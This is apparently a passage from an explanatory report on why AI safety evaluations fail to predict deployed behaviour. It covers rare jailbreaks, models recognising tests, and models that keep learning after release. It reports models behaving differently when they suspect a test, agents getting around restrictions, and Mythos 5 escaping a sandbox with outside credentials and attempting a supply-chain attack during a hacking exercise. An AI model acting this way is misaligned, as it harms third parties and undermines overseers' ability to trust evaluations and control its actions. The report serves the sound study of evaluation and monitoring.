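Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) replayed conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were much larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

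### Common failures and rare attacks

A representative sample of conversations is good for measuring what ordinary users will encounter, including failures that no tester thought to look for, but not for measuring rare attacks. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a particular kind of jailbreak, a sample of 200,000 will contain about two, which is too few to show whether an update made the jailbreak more effective. Collecting 200 examples would take about 20 million conversations, while a tester could write 200 in a few days.

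Larger samples would not help with an attack invented after release, since no past conversation contains it. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they measured the overall rate of misbehaviour. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal needs several turns, and the replay contains only messages that people wrote in response to the old model.

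The samples also left out conversations with attached files, because OpenAI's software could not process them, so the forecasts don't cover attacks that arrive in an attachment, such as a picture with hidden text. Nor did the samples include temporary chats, business accounts or use through OpenAI's API.

The audit can also miss rare behaviours. The researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, which gives a looser limit than the rule of three. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. At ten million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur more than 280 times daily without the audit finding it.

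Difficult prompts have the opposite weakness, since they don't show how often users will encounter a failure. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues count this as a wrong prediction by the suite. But both results could be right if the new model handled common requests better and difficult ones worse, in which case the suite detected a security regression that the overall rate didn't show.

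OpenAI continues to use both approaches. The card for its October 2026 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on difficult prompts, images, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In an account of safety problems with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI describes turning failures from internal use into adversarial tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. This suggests that adversarial tests can predict real behaviour when they are based on real failures of the same kind of system.

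### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or just differently, so the result may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

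Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. When real conversations were replayed to simulate use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on every measure, so this method avoids most of the difference between tests and real use.

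More recent models seem more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that possibility. To interpret it, a developer would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility in real work, because if the rates were equal, the thought would not distinguish tests from real use.

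Voiced suspicion is also an incomplete measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If models write down less of their reasoning, they could voice suspicion less often even while suspecting tests more often.

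A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score.

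One possible explanation is that an agent that thinks a test measures persistence will try to get around a restriction, when the test actually measures whether it obeys. Such a test overstates the danger in real use. As with a judge's errors, a constant gap would do little harm when comparing two versions. But if the gap changes, then

change in test score = change in real behaviour + change in the gap

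Suppose two versions of a model each obey restrictions 95% of the time in real use, but the old one scores 80% in the test and the new one scores 88%, only because it is better at guessing what the test measures. The developer would see an 8-point improvement where real use had not changed, and a gain like this could hide a real regression of up to 8 points in the next version. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and behaviour in real use.

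### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

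UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that the model did not seem to act correctly on evidence that its attack would harm real people. The institute also notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. It therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. This is sensible, because a model that attacks when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it mistakes real use for one.

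Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement could have come from better training or from awareness of being tested.

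According to Anthropic figures that Help Net Security reported in November 2026, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

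A simple calculation shows how much suspicion could matter. Suppose it prevents all misbehaviour in a share q of the scenarios and has no effect in the rest. The rate in the rest is then

u = 3.1% / (1 − q)

| Share of scenarios in which suspicion prevents misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in the rest |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 12.4% |
| 92% | 39% |

Suspicion of being tested would have to prevent misbehaviour in about 92% of scenarios to explain the whole improvement, assuming it had no effect on Mythos 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from a separate set of automated audits that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If suspicion were about as influential in the sandbox, most of the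 fall from 39% would be real. AISI's 96% is high enough to explain the whole fall, but only if the model acted on its suspicion nearly every time.

Small differences between models are much less reliable. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, slightly more than Mythos 5.2, but awareness shaped a choice in 36% of Opus 5.5's audit transcripts. The same calculation gives 5.2% for Opus 5.5 and 5.4% for Mythos 5.2, which reverses their order.

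As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. One way to find out is to suppress the model's internal features associated with suspicion and run the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. The method is uncertain because a feature associated with fake or suspicious content may also help a model recognise a real scam.

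Experts have not settled how much weight tests before release deserve. The 25 specialists interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence. A honeypot is a staged opportunity to misbehave, such as an unguarded password, and it is much less informative if the model detects that it is staged.

### Models that keep learning after release

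Even a perfectly realistic test measures only the version of the model that was tested. Most language models don't learn from conversations after release, because their weights stay fixed until the developer releases another version. With continual learning, the weights change during use, so the model customers are using after six months differs from the one that passed the tests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant may gradually learn that objections usually come from honest people, and refuse less often. An attacker who pretends to be a security tester would then be more likely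 to succeed, even though nobody had attacked the assistant before. This is plausible because in the fine-tuning experiments, a few hundred harmless examples weakened some models' refusals.

If a memory feature stores a harmful note about a user, the company can delete it, but there is no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. The company can restore an earlier copy of the model, but then it loses everything useful the model has learned since.

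Tests of a learning model therefore have to continue after release, and the choice of baseline matters as much as it does in drift monitoring. Suppose an assistant starts by refusing 98% of 1,000 harmful prompts and loses 0.05 percentage points a day. The daily loss is half a prompt, too small for a test of this size to detect. After 100 days the loss is 50 prompts, which a paired comparison with the originally approved version would detect easily. The company has to keep that version as the baseline rather than replace it every time the model passes.

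Another problem with frequent testing is that a model that learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A company can avoid this by testing a temporary copy and then deleting it, but it also has to keep the results out of the live model's training data.

The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs retesting, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety. The first suggestion requires a measure of drift that reflects security. The certified regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculated are one such limit, but they work only for small updates. Counting changed weights would be easier, but a small change in the weights can greatly affect refusals.

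The article also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which could reveal damage before the answers change. Nobody has mature tools for this, and a company could easily check the wrong mechanism. The fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests while complying with them, so a check of recognition alone would have missed the problem. According to the article, continual learning had not yet reached the most capable models at scale by January 2026, so there is still some time to develop better tools. Simpler systems already learn during use, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016, and their test results can be out of date within a day.
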